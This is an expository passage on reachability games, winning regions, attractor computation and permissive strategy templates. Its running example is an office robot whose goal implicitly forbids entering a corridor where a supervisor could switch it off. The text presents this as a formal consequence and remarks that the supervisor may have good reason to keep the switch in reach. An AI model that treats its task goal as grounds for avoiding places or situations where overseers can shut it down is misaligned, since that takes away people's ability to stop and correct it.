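# Winning regions: how reachability goals in games and Markov decision processes induce implicit safety constraints

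## Goals, games and the formal meaning of safety

A reachability goal is a requirement to eventually reach a certain state, such as one where a parcel has been delivered or a computation has finished. Computer scientists study such goals in a simple model where a controller moves step by step through a set of states, and an opponent or chance also influences where it ends up. Some steps are irreversible, and a wrong one may put the goal permanently out of reach. A controller that must reach the goal without fail therefore has to stay within the winning region, the set of states from which it can still guarantee success. The stated goal does not include this constraint, but it applies from the first move until the controller reaches the goal.

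The model developed in automata theory and logic and later became important in program verification and in synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a description of what it should achieve. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard definitions, and Cambridge University Press published it in print in 2026.

### Game graphs and strategies

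A game graph is a finite set of states joined by arrows. Each state belongs to either the controller or the environment. A token starts on one of the states, and the owner of that state chooses an outgoing arrow and moves the token along it. The owner of the next state then does the same, and this continues forever. The resulting infinite path is called a play. Every state has at least one outgoing arrow, so a play never gets stuck. An absorbing state, whose only arrow leads back to itself, represents the end of a game.

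In this basic version, the players take turns, nothing is random, and both see everything that happens. The environment is whatever the controller does not command, such as a rival, a user or a jammed lock. Treating a lock as a player lets us work out what the controller can achieve in the worst case, and doesn't imply that the lock has intentions.

A strategy is a rule that gives the controller's next move for every possible history of play. Because that move can depend on the entire history, a strategy is in general an infinite object. A positional strategy is much simpler, since its moves depend only on the current state.

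The target is the set of states that count as success. The controller's objective is to make the play visit the target at least once, and the environment's objective is to keep the play out of the target forever. A strategy is winning from a state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy visits the target. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy.

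The two players cannot both have winning strategies from the same state, because the play produced by following both would have to visit the target and also avoid it. In turn-based games where both players see everything, one of them always has a winning strategy, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time and neither has one. For this result, Bertrand and colleagues cite a general theorem, Borel determinacy, which covers reachability and every other objective in their book. The states of a game graph therefore fall into two groups, those from which the controller can force a visit to the target and those from which the environment can prevent one forever.

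### The office robot

The running example is a small game graph. A robot in the hall of an office building must reach a certain room, the goal. It can take the stairs, try a door that sometimes sticks, or go down a corridor where a supervisor may switch it off.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Robot | Stairs, door, corridor |
| Stairs | Robot | Goal |
| Door | Environment | Goal, hall |
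| Corridor | Environment | Goal, off |
| Goal | (absorbing) | Goal |
| Off | (absorbing) | Off |

The target is the single state "goal". At the door, the environment either lets the robot through or sends it back to the hall, where it may try again. The graph does not limit how often the environment can send the robot back, so a play that alternates between hall and door forever is legal. In the corridor, the environment either lets the robot pass or switches it off permanently. A second version of the example removes only the stairs, leaving the hall with two exits, the door and the corridor.

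### When chance makes the moves

Often the controller faces chance but no opponent, and the usual model is then a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the controller picks an action, possibly at random, and each action has known probabilities of leading to the various next states. A strategy and a starting state now determine the probability of each event that might occur along the way, including a visit to the target, instead of determining a single play.

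"Guaranteeing" the goal can now mean several things. A strategy wins surely if every play it can produce reaches the target, as in a game graph. It wins almost surely if it reaches the target with probability one, and positively if that probability is above zero. The value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the target that any strategy achieves from that state.

The difference between sure and almost-sure winning matters, and Bertrand and colleagues illustrate it with two states and one action. From the first state, the action leads to the target with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the token where it is. The probability of still waiting after *n* attempts is (½)ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows, so the controller wins almost surely. It does not win surely, because the play in which every attempt fails is possible, although it has probability zero. If a failed attempt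 instead sends the token to an absorbing dead end, the controller reaches the target with probability ½ and so wins only positively.

Each sense of winning has its own winning region. Every surely winning state is also almost surely winning, and every almost surely winning state is also positively winning, so the regions are nested, with the sure region innermost. A claim that a goal "requires" the controller to avoid some state is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sense of winning.

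### Safety and liveness

The vocabulary for constraints comes from work on concurrent programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of properties one might want to prove about such a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's first worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. It is a safety property that the first never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually terminates.

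*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave safety and liveness the formal definitions that the field still uses. In these definitions, an execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is the set of executions that satisfy it.

- A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

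A producer that puts a message into a full buffer violates a safety property at that step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Termination is a liveness property, and no finite observation can refute the claim that a program will terminate, because a program that has run for a million steps may still halt at the next one. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary monitor that watches an execution one observation at a time. After finitely many observations, the monitor can always reject an execution that violates a safety property, but it can never do so for a liveness property.

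Like termination, "eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property because it allows indefinite delay. However many rounds the office robot has made between hall and door, it may still get through on the next attempt. An observer can confirm success as soon as the robot reaches the room, but would have to watch forever to establish failure. With a deadline, as in "reach the goal within ten steps", the property becomes a safety property, because a monitor can reject the execution after ten steps if the robot has not reached the goal.

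Lamport (2025) argues in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a requirement with no time limit is useless in theory but useful in practice. A program that is bound to terminate may still take a billion years. But it is easier to prove that a program terminates at all than to prove that it terminates in time, and a program that never terminates certainly does not terminate soon enough. Safety alone is not enough either, because a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. For example, a robot that never leaves the hall is never switched off in the corridor, but it also never reaches its destination.

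Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the robot must reach the goal without entering the corridor on the way. This requirement has a safety part, that the robot never enters the corridor before reaching the goal, and a liveness part, that it eventually reaches the goal. The whole requirement is not a safety property, because a robot that shuttles between hall and door forever violates it without ever making an irreparable mistake, and it is not a liveness property either, because entering the corridor too early violates it beyond repair.

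Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *P* be any property, and let *C(P)* be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can be continued to some sequence in *P*. This is the strongest safety property that follows from *P*, since it excludes a sequence only when some finite beginning has no continuation in *P*. Let *L* contain every sequence in *P* together with every sequence outside *C(P)*. The only sequences in *L* that also lie in *C(P)* are those in *P*, so the intersection of the two sets is *P*. To show that *L* is a liveness property, we need to show that every finite sequence has a continuation in *L*. If the finite sequence can be continued to a sequence in *P*, that continuation is in *L*. Otherwise, all its continuations fall outside *C(P)* and are therefore in *L*.

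In Lamport's example, *P* requires a counter to start at zero, go up by one at a time, and eventually stop. *C(P)* keeps the first two requirements but not the third, so it also allows a counter that goes up forever. The requirement to stop is entirely in *L*. Safety and liveness are also proved differently. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break, while liveness proofs typically use a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

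The split is not unique. Alpern and Schneider also showed that, if there are at least two states, any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, so we learn little about a requirement from a decomposition alone. The informative part is *C(P)*, which is unique and excludes every execution that *P* rules out in finite time.

A similar theory exists for probabilistic systems. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) replaces the single sequence of states with a tree whose branches are the possible continuations, each with a probability, and proves that every property of such trees is again the conjunction of a safety and a liveness property. Reaching a state marked *b* with probability at least 0.5 is a liveness property, because any finite part of a tree can be extended with enough *b* states to satisfy it. Reaching *b* with probability at least 0.5 while passing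 only through states marked *a* is neither a safety nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because, once more than half of the probability has gone to states marked neither *a* nor *b* without first reaching *b*, no extension of the tree can satisfy it.

### A technical word

In ordinary engineering, safety concerns harm. Course notes from CCSU (Central Connecticut State University), which follow Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, define it as a system's ability to operate without danger of injuring or killing people and without damage to its environment. The formal definition depends only on when a violation becomes visible, not on whether it harms anyone. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explains that the names "safety" and "liveness" came from Petri nets, an older formalism for concurrent systems,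 and describes safety as what a program is allowed to do.

A goal that implies a safety property in this sense does not necessarily make anyone safer. "The robot never injures anyone" is a safety property, but so is "the robot never enters the corridor where its supervisor could switch it off". The second protects only the robot's chances of finishing its errand, and the supervisor may have had good reason to want the switch within reach. Conversely, "the ambulance eventually arrives" is a liveness property, even though lives depend on it.

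### The puzzle

For the bare goal "eventually reach the target", the safety part of the decomposition excludes nothing. Every finite sequence of states can be extended to one that contains a target state, so *C(P)* is the set of all sequences. As far as the theorem goes, a controller with this goal may do anything for any finite number of steps.

In a small world with only a starting state, a target and a pit, the controller can move from the start to either the target or the pit, but the only arrow out of the pit leads back into it. A controller that enters the pit before reaching the target has failed at an identifiable step and can't recover. The goal of reaching the target therefore implies a safety property, "never enter the pit before reaching the target", even though the goal seemed to have no safety content.

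The two conclusions differ because the definition of liveness allows any sequence of states, including those that are impossible in the graph. After "start, pit", the continuation to "target" still satisfies the goal under this definition, although no arrow leads from the pit to the target. The constraint therefore comes from the goal and the graph together. Lamport notes that someone who knows the program can often tell that a liveness property will fail without watching any execution. Liveness can also be defined relative to a system, so that only the continuations the system permits count.

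The office robot is a harder case than the pit. Entering "off" makes the goal unreachable, but the robot never chooses to enter it. It can choose the corridor, from which an arrow leads to the goal. Whether a robot that must reach the goal may still go that way depends on what the environment can do there. The choice looks different if the stairs are gone and the only other exit is a door that might stick forever. Settling both versions requires the attractor, which *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) defines as the set of states from which a player can reach a given set against every strategy of the other player.

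## Computing the states from which a goal can be forced

To compute the attractor of a target, we start with the target states and work backwards. A state's successors are the states its outgoing arrows lead to. In each round, we add every controller state with at least one successor in the set so far, and every environment state whose successors are all in the set so far. One successor is enough at a controller state because the controller can choose to move there, but at an environment state the environment could choose any successor outside the set. We stop when a round adds no new states.

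In symbols, let *T* be the target and *Aᵢ* the set after *i* rounds:

- *A₀* = *T*
- *Aᵢ₊₁* = *Aᵢ* ∪ {controller states with some successor in *Aᵢ*} ∪ {environment states with all successors in *Aᵢ*}

The attractor is the union of all the sets *Aᵢ*. Each *Aᵢ* contains the states from which the controller can win in at most *i* moves, counting both players' moves (Grädel, 2016, *Logic and Games*). In a graph with *n* states, at most *n* − 1 rounds can add states, because each round before the last adds at least one. The method is a form of backward induction, which Fijalkow and colleagues trace in *Games on Graphs* to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work.

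### The office robot with stairs

For the office robot, the computation takes three rounds.

| Round | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goal | It is the target |
| 1 | Stairs | The robot moves, and the only arrow leads to the goal |
| 2 | Hall | The robot moves and can choose the stairs |
| 3 | Door | The environment moves, but both arrows (to the goal and the hall) lead into the set |

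The door has an arrow to the goal, but it joins only in round 3 because the environment can send the robot from there back to the hall, which joins in round 2. The corridor also has an arrow to the goal, but it never joins because the environment can switch the robot off there, and "off" leads only to itself.

The robot can therefore force its way to the goal from the hall and from the door, since the worst that can happen at the door is a return to the hall, where it can take the stairs. It can't do so from the corridor. If we remove the stairs, only the door and the corridor have arrows to the goal, and at both the environment can choose a different arrow. The first round then adds no states, so the attractor contains only the goal.

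### Ranks and the winning strategy

The rank of a state is the round in which it enters the attractor. The goal has rank 0, the stairs 1, the hall 2 and the door 3. States that never enter it have no finite rank.

From any ranked state, the controller can win by always moving to a successor of lower rank. Such a successor exists until the play reaches the target, because a controller state receives rank *k* + 1 only if it has a successor of rank *k* or less. An environment state receives rank *k* + 1 only if all its successors have rank *k* or less, so every environment move also lowers the rank. Since the rank is a non-negative whole number that falls at every step, the play must reach the target. The strategy depends only on the current state, so it is positional.

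In the hall, this strategy is to take the stairs, the only exit with a lower rank. Other strategies also win. For example, a robot that tries the door ten times and then takes the stairs is certain to arrive, although each attempt moves it from rank 2 to rank 3.

The rank is also the number of steps the controller needs when the environment delays as long as it can. In a finite game graph, a controller that can force a visit to the target can therefore force one within *n* − 1 steps, even though "eventually reach the goal" sets no deadline. The office robot needs at most three steps from any state where it can surely win.

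### Why one side always wins

The controller wins from every state in the attractor by following the rank strategy. To prove determinacy, we must also show that the environment wins from every other state.

If a controller state is outside the attractor, all its successors are outside too, because otherwise the state would have joined in the next round. If an environment state is outside, at least one of its successors is also outside, because otherwise the state would have joined once the last of its successors had. So if a play starts outside the attractor and the environment always moves to a successor outside it, the play never enters the attractor and never visits the target.

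Every state is therefore winning for exactly one player, and the attractor is the controller's winning region. The proof does not need Borel determinacy. It also shows that if any strategy wins from a state, even one that remembers the past, the positional rank strategy wins from it too.

The complement of the attractor is a trap for the controller, meaning that the environment can keep the play inside it forever. In the office, the trap consists of the corridor and "off". The environment may still let the robot out, as when a supervisor lets it through the corridor, but the robot cannot force this.

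Determinacy depends on the two players having exactly opposite aims. Grädel describes a game in which each player tries to leave the other without a move, and an endless play counts as a draw. From some states, neither player can force a win, because each can avoid losing by keeping the play going indefinitely.

### The same game from the other side

The environment aims to keep the play out of the target forever, which is a safety property. The same graph is therefore a reachability game for the controller and a safety game for the environment, and a solution to either game also solves the other.

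We can also compute the trap by shrinking a set instead of growing one. The set starts as all states outside the target. Each round removes the controller states that have some successor outside the current set and the environment states that have no successor inside it. For the office robot, the set starts as stairs, hall, door, corridor and "off". The first round removes the stairs, the second removes the hall and the third removes the door, which leaves the corridor and "off". Each round removes the same state that the attractor computation adds in that round.

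The duality also works with the roles reversed. Suppose the robot only has to avoid being switched off. We then compute the environment's attractor of "off", which adds the corridor in the first round and nothing after that, because the robot can leave the hall by another exit. The robot can stay on forever from the other four states, which are also the four from which it can force a visit to the goal. Without the stairs, the two sets differ, because the robot can still avoid "off" from the hall and the door by going back and forth between them, but it cannot force a visit to the goal from either.

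To handle goals that combine reachability and safety, such as reaching a target without first entering a forbidden state, one can run the same computation but never add a forbidden state to the winning set. *Games and controller synthesis* (2021), a course sheet from LaBRI, the computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, sets this problem as an exercise.

### What the computation costs

If we rechecked every arrow in every round, the work could grow with the number of rounds times the number of arrows. A faster algorithm gives each environment state a counter, which starts at the number of its successors. Whenever a state joins the attractor, the algorithm follows each of its incoming arrows backwards. If the arrow comes from a controller state, that state joins at once. If it comes from an environment state, the algorithm lowers that state's counter by one, and the state joins when its counter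 reaches zero. In the office, the door's counter starts at two, drops to one when the goal joins, and drops to zero when the hall joins. The corridor's counter also starts at two, but it drops to one and stays there, so the corridor never joins.

The algorithm follows each arrow at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) states the bound as *O*(|*E*|), where |*E*| is the number of arrows, and proves that the problem becomes much harder (PSPACE-complete) when the controller must visit several targets.

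Deciding whether the controller wins from a given state is P-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide it in polynomial time, and that every other problem with a polynomial-time algorithm translates into it using very little memory. Grädel shows that the problem is equivalent to reasoning with Horn formulas, which consist of rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does that one". In the office, "goal" is given as a fact, and the graph supplies the rules:

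- If goal, then stairs.
- If stairs, then hall. If door, then hall. If corridor, then hall.
- If goal and hall, then door.
- If goal and off, then corridor.

The winning states are exactly the ones we can derive. Without the stairs, we could derive "hall" only from "door" or "corridor", and "door" only from "goal" and "hall" together. The hall and the door would then depend on each other, so we could derive neither. This circular dependency corresponds to a loop in the building, where the robot may go back and forth forever.

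### Graphs too large to list

A linear-time algorithm is little help if the graph is enormous. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* gives the example of a system with twenty bits and two decimal digits, which already has more than 100 million states. Every further bit doubles the number. Symbolic algorithms work with compact descriptions of whole sets of states instead of listing them one by one. One such description, the binary decision diagram, can represent "all states in which the fifth bit is off" in constant space. The algorithm computes each round of the attractor with a few operations on these descriptions.

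With integer or real variables, the graph can be infinite, so formulas replace lists of states and the rounds may never end. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games* (2024) describes a robot that may leave a mine once it has collected a required number of samples. The first round adds the states where the robot has enough samples, the second adds those where it is one short, and so on. The robot can leave from any starting number, because it can always collect at least one more sample. A technique called attractor acceleration replaces the infinite sequence of rounds with this single argument. The number of missing samples serves as the rank.

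Sometimes no single number falls at every step. In an example from *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026), the controller must bring an integer *y* down to zero. Each time it lowers *y*, the environment can reset a second integer *x* to any value, and the controller may have to bring *x* down before it can lower *y* again. The argument that the controller wins combines both integers. At every step, either *y* falls, or *y* stays the same and *x* falls. Earlier tools failed on this game because they had to search for the whole argument at once, whereas the paper's method builds it from simpler arguments. The method can also reuse an argument, which in another example avoids repeating the same reasoning about 200 times.

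No algorithm can solve every infinite-state game. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, therefore look for a ranking certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. Wherever the number is non-negative and the play has not yet reached the target, the controller must have a move that lowers it by at least one without making it negative, and every move by the environment must do the same. Unlike the rank, the certificate need not give the shortest guaranteed distance, so a simple polynomial may be enough. The controller can win from any state where the certificate is non-negative, but may also be able to win from states where it is negative, so the certificate can miss winning states that the attractor includes.

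Their main test is a game between Cinderella and her stepmother, with five buckets in a circle. Each turn, the stepmother pours in one litre, divided as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows, and she can force this whenever the capacity of each bucket is below two litres. Her strategy is to keep two non-neighbouring buckets level. Cinderella can empty only one of them per turn, so the level in the other rises towards one litre, until a final litre makes it overflow. Earlier automated methods had solved the game only for particular capacities, the largest being 2 − 10⁻²⁰. The new method found one strategy for every capacity below two, in 0.9 seconds.

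Chatterjee and colleagues also show that in infinite games, the controller can sometimes guarantee a win without guaranteeing a deadline. Suppose the environment picks any number, and the controller then counts down from it until it passes zero. The controller always wins, but at the start there is no upper bound on the number of steps it will need, and no ranking certificate exists. If the environment has only finitely many choices at each step, a certificate exists whenever the controller can win.

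Machine learning can help find such functions. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains a neural network on sampled runs of a system to act as a ranking function, then uses a constraint solver to check the required conditions over every state. If the check fails, the solver returns a counterexample for further training. This method verifies an existing system and involves no opponent. *SemML* (2025) addresses games, and trains a model to compare moves and prefer those that win sooner. In a reachability game, the ranks would give that comparison exactly, but only after the full computation.

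For systems that move continuously, *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) trains a network to approximate a function that marks out the reachable set, and again uses a solver to bound the error over the whole domain. In one example, the network met a bound of 0.3 on its training loss, but within 22 seconds the solver found a counterexample to a bound of 0.27. An error this large can leave states near the edge of the set undecided. The check also limits the size of the network, because every extra layer or neuron makes the formulas harder to solve.

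## How a goal becomes a constraint on every move

A controller that must win surely has to stay in the attractor, its winning region, until the play reaches the target. A short argument by contradiction proves this.

### The proof

Suppose a controller follows a winning strategy, and some play reaches a state *s* outside the winning region before visiting the target. Let *h* be the history up to that point. For a new game that starts at *s*, we can define a strategy that always makes the move the original strategy would make if *h* had come first.

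Every play that follows the new strategy from *s* is then the tail of a play that follows the original strategy. The original strategy wins, so the longer play visits the target. It does not do so during *h*, so it must do so in the tail. The new strategy therefore wins from *s*, which contradicts the assumption that *s* is outside the winning region.

A strategy isn't winning if even one play that follows it leaves the region, however unlikely the environment's moves in that play.

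Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, proves a general version for shrinkable goals. A goal is shrinkable if removing the first state from any sequence that satisfies it leaves a sequence that still satisfies it. For such goals, a winning strategy keeps the play in the winning region forever. Reaching a target is not shrinkable, because the removed state may be the only target state in the sequence, so the proof above has to assume that *h* does not visit the target.

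### Forbidden moves

The implied constraint is to stay in the winning region until the play reaches the target. Only the controller can break it, because a non-target environment state joins the attractor only once all its successors have joined, so none of its moves leads out of the region. The forbidden moves are therefore the arrows from non-target controller states inside the region to states outside it. Once we know the region, we can find them all in a single pass over the arrows. The controller always has another move, because every non-target controller state in the region has a successor of lower rank.

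In the office with stairs, the winning region consists of the goal, the stairs, the hall and the door. The robot controls four arrows before it reaches the goal: three out of the hall and one from the stairs to the goal. Only the arrow from the hall to the corridor leaves the region, so it is the only forbidden move.

A robot that takes the corridor may still reach the goal if the supervisor lets it pass. The play "hall, corridor, goal" satisfies the goal but violates the implied constraint. The constraint therefore follows from the requirement to guarantee the goal whatever the environment does, not from the goal as a condition on single plays.

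The pit was a simpler case because every play that enters it before reaching the target fails. In the office without stairs, no strategy wins from the hall. The theorem applies only to winning strategies, so it rules out nothing there.

### When the constraint ends

After the first visit to the target, every continuation satisfies the goal, so the constraint no longer applies. In *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, Zhu and De Giacomo define the controller's permitted moves this way. It must stay in the winning region until it visits the goal, and any move is allowed afterwards. If we added an arrow from the target to the pit in the small world with a start, a target and a pit, the controller still could not enter the pit before visiting the target, but it could do so afterwards.

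Some goals recur. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. A requirement to visit a target infinitely often is a Büchi goal, after the logician Julius Büchi. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out how these goals differ:

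- A play that reaches a target still does so if we add states at the beginning, but may not if we remove some.
- A play that avoids a set of states still does so if we remove states from the beginning, but may not if we add some.
- A play that visits a target infinitely often still does so in both cases.

Büchi goals are therefore shrinkable, and by Faella's result their constraint applies throughout the play. If the office robot has to deliver parcels forever and the goal's only arrow leads back to the hall, the corridor is forbidden on every round. A recurring goal can also rule out some target states. If a target state's only arrow led to the pit, the controller could visit that state once but never return, so the state would lie outside the winning region.

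### Staying inside is not enough

A robot that keeps trying the sticky door never makes a forbidden move, but if the environment sends it back every time, it stays in the winning region forever without reaching the goal.

For a safety goal, staying in the winning region is all the controller has to do, because the region contains none of the states it must avoid. For a reachability goal, staying inside only preserves the ability to win. A strategy wins from a state in the region exactly when it meets two conditions:

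- It never makes a forbidden move before the play reaches the target.
- No play that follows it stays in the region forever without visiting the target.

The second condition is the progress requirement. The rank strategy meets it, and so does the robot that tries the door ten times before taking the stairs, since it arrives after at most 22 moves. If it tried the door a thousand times, it would arrive after at most 2,002 moves.

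In a finite game graph, every winning strategy has a limit on how many moves it can take to reach the target from a given state. The histories that follow the strategy from that state and have not yet reached the target form a tree. Each history has only finitely many possible next moves, so by König's lemma, an infinite tree would contain an infinite branch, which would be a play that never reaches the target. A winning strategy allows no such play, so the tree is finite, and its longest branch gives the latest possible arrival. No single limit covers all winning strategies.

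Only the first condition is a safety property, so a monitor can never detect a violation of the second. Krishna and colleagues face the same difficulty with recurring events, such as a door that should keep opening. Their monitor outputs a number between zero and one rather than a final verdict. This number converges to the right answer if the gaps between events never exceed some fixed limit, even an unknown one.

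### Why no strategy allows every way of winning

A designer may prefer not to commit to one strategy in advance. If a controller has a list of every move compatible with its goal, it can take on another task as well, or choose a different move when a motor fails. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, trace this idea to Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham's 1987 work on supervisory control, the study of how to restrict a system as little as possible.

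We let a strategy allow several moves after a given history, and call it winning if the controller wins whichever allowed moves it chooses. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) consider one strategy at least as permissive as another if it allows every play that the other allows.

Every safety game has a most permissive winning strategy, which allows exactly the moves that stay in the winning region. Staying in the region is enough to win, so this strategy is winning. Any play it excludes would leave the region, so no winning strategy can allow that play.

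Reachability games generally have no most permissive strategy. For each number *n*, the office robot has a winning strategy that tries the door up to *n* times and then takes the stairs. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all of these, so it would have to allow another attempt at the door after any number of failures. But because such a strategy only lists the allowed moves after each history, allowing every finite beginning of a play also allows the whole play. It would therefore allow the robot to try the door forever, and would not be winning.

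Conversely, Bernet and colleagues prove that if a game has a most permissive winning strategy, then every play that stays in the winning region wins, so the game is essentially a safety game. They give this as one reason work on supervisory control has concentrated on safety.

One solution is to limit the delay. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) allows only moves that bring the play closer to the target, so in the hall only the stairs are allowed. Bernet and colleagues instead look for a strategy that allows every play of every positional winning strategy. They add a counter for visits to unwanted states and treat an overflow as a loss, which turns the original goal into a safety goal.

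For the office robot, this counter acts as a deadline. There are five states other than the goal, and the counter overflows on the sixth visit to any of them. The robot may try the door once, but if that fails it must take the stairs, because a second failure would leave too little time to reach the goal. A larger counter would allow more attempts, and the counter can be made arbitrarily large.

Zhu and De Giacomo describe all the winning strategies with two sets of allowed moves. The "deferring" set contains every move that stays in the winning region, and the "non-deferring" set contains only moves that bring the play closer to the goal. They prove that a strategy wins exactly when it always chooses from the deferring set and, on every play, eventually chooses only from the non-deferring set. A strategy can switch as late as the last move before the goal, and after the goal both sets contain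 every move.

This description does not contradict the impossibility result, because "eventually" is a condition on the whole play, not a rule about the next move. On 391 benchmark problems, finding both sets took only slightly longer than finding a single winning strategy.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, attach the conditions to individual arrows, which they call edges. A strategy template consists of up to three kinds of condition:

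- The controller must never take an unsafe edge.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting state of any of them infinitely often, the controller must take some edge in the group infinitely often.
- The controller may take a co-live edge only finitely often.

Unsafe edges are the forbidden moves, while live groups and co-live edges express progress. The paper illustrates them on a graph with six states, *a* to *f*, where the controller moves at *a* and *d*.

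| Goal | Template |
|---|---|
| Never visit *f* | *d*→*e* is unsafe |
| Visit *c* or *d* infinitely often | *a*→*c* and *a*→*d* form a live group |
| Visit *b* only finitely often | *a*→*b*, *d*→*b* and *d*→*e* are co-live |

Any strategy that respects all three templates achieves all three goals. The controller can build one by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and taking turns among the remaining edges at each state. Templates also make it easy to adapt. Suppose the controller is pursuing the goal in the second row by going back and forth between *a* and *d*, and the edge from *a* to *d* fails. The template shows that *a*→*c* also works, so the controller can switch to it without solving the game again.

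A template that forbids only the unsafe edges of a safety game allows every winning strategy, but a template with live groups can exclude some. For example, the parcel robot's template requires it to take the stairs infinitely often if it is in the hall infinitely often. A robot that tries the door first on each round and takes the stairs only if the door sticks always delivers its parcel. But if the door always opens, it never takes the stairs and so violates the template.

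When a designer combines several goals, these exclusions can make the method miss solutions. In one example from the paper, the controller must visit *b* only finitely often, and must also either visit *b* infinitely often or eventually stay at *a* forever. It can satisfy both goals from every state by going to *a* and staying there. But the template for the either-or goal requires repeated moves towards *b*, and the other template allows those moves only finitely often. The algorithm then tries to avoid the states where the templates conflict, including *a*, and wrongly reports that the controller cannot win from any state.

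Such failures did not occur in the paper's tests. Anand and colleagues ran their tool on about 200 games adapted from a competition for synthesis programs, and on more than 1,400 others made by adding random goals to competition games. The tool returned the full winning region every time, except in one game that exceeded the ten-second time limit. When goals arrived one by one, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established algorithm that had to restart after each new goal. Random goals may conflict less often than goals a designer chooses for one machine, so the tests do not show how common such failures would be in use.

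They also disabled randomly chosen edges in more than 200 games. Even with 30% of the edges faulty, most templates still worked without recomputation.

### Templates with chance and simultaneous moves

Phalakarn and colleagues extend templates to games in which some moves are random and the controller must win with probability one. In these games, some of the progress toward the goal can come from random moves. Their method also covers goals that the controller needs to reach only once.

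For such a goal, the algorithm first finds the states from which the play reaches the target with probability one whatever the players do. In the office with stairs, these are the goal and the stairs. The algorithm then prohibits every controller edge that leaves the winning region, and marks as co-live every controller edge that stays in the region but does not lead to one of the states found first. The office robot must therefore never take the corridor and may take the door only finitely often. These constraints allow exactly the winning strategies, including those that try the door a thousand times.

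Deleting the co-live edge would leave only the stairs. Phalakarn and colleagues instead let the controller choose at random and reduce a co-live edge's weight each time it takes that edge. Suppose the door and the stairs start with equal weight, and each attempt at the door halves its weight. The robot then tries the door with probability 1/2 on its first visit to the hall, 1/3 on its second and 1/5 on its third. It tries the door at least three times with probability at most 1/30, and forever with probability zero. The robot wins almost surely but not surely, because it could still try the door forever.

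*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which both players move at the same time. In one example, two robots move around a small grid, and the controlled robot must enter a green area alone. In each round, each robot chooses to go clockwise or anticlockwise without seeing the other's choice. Whatever fixed choices the controlled robot makes, the other robot has a strategy that always blocks it, so the controlled robot has to choose at random.

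Forbidden moves carry over easily to this setting. An action is unsafe if some simultaneous action by the opponent would take the play out of the winning region, and avoiding unsafe actions again captures every winning strategy in a safety game. Progress is harder to describe, because giving the right actions a positive probability is not enough if that probability shrinks too quickly. If a robot chooses clockwise with probability 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, it may never go clockwise. The new live groups therefore require the probabilities to add up to infinity over infinitely many visits, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. For co-live actions, the sum must stay finite.

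As in the turn-based case, these progress conditions exclude some winning strategies, so templates for different goals can conflict. The paper's experiments added random goals to four games with at least 20 states each. With one Büchi goal added to an existing one, the templates conflicted in at most 36% of the samples, and conflicts became more common with each further goal.

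## Reaching a goal with probability one in a Markov decision process

Without the stairs, the office robot has no strategy that reaches the goal on every play, because the door might stick forever. If each attempt instead opens the door with probability one half, the problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), where chance replaces the environment. The robot can then reach the goal with probability one by trying the door until it opens. The hall is in a winning region again, and the goal implies a constraint that the robot must respect.

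### Tossing a coin until it lands heads

A controller that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads succeeds almost surely but not surely, since an endless run of tails is possible. As Bertrand and colleagues point out, a computation modelled on the attractor misses this almost-sure win, because it would add "still tossing" only after adding all of that state's possible next states, which include "still tossing" itself. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, give the general rule that, for sure winning, an MDP is equivalent to a game in which an opponent makes the random moves.

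Sure and almost-sure winning differ only if the graph has loops. If every play ends in an absorbing state after a limited number of moves, each possible play has a positive probability, so a strategy that wins with probability one allows no losing play. In the coin example, the only losing play is infinitely long and has probability zero.

We turn the office without stairs into an MDP by letting the robot choose between the door and the corridor when it is in the hall. The door leads to the goal or back to the hall, each with probability ½. In the corridor, the supervisor lets the robot pass or switches it off, each with probability ½.

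### Any chance of leaving the region is too much

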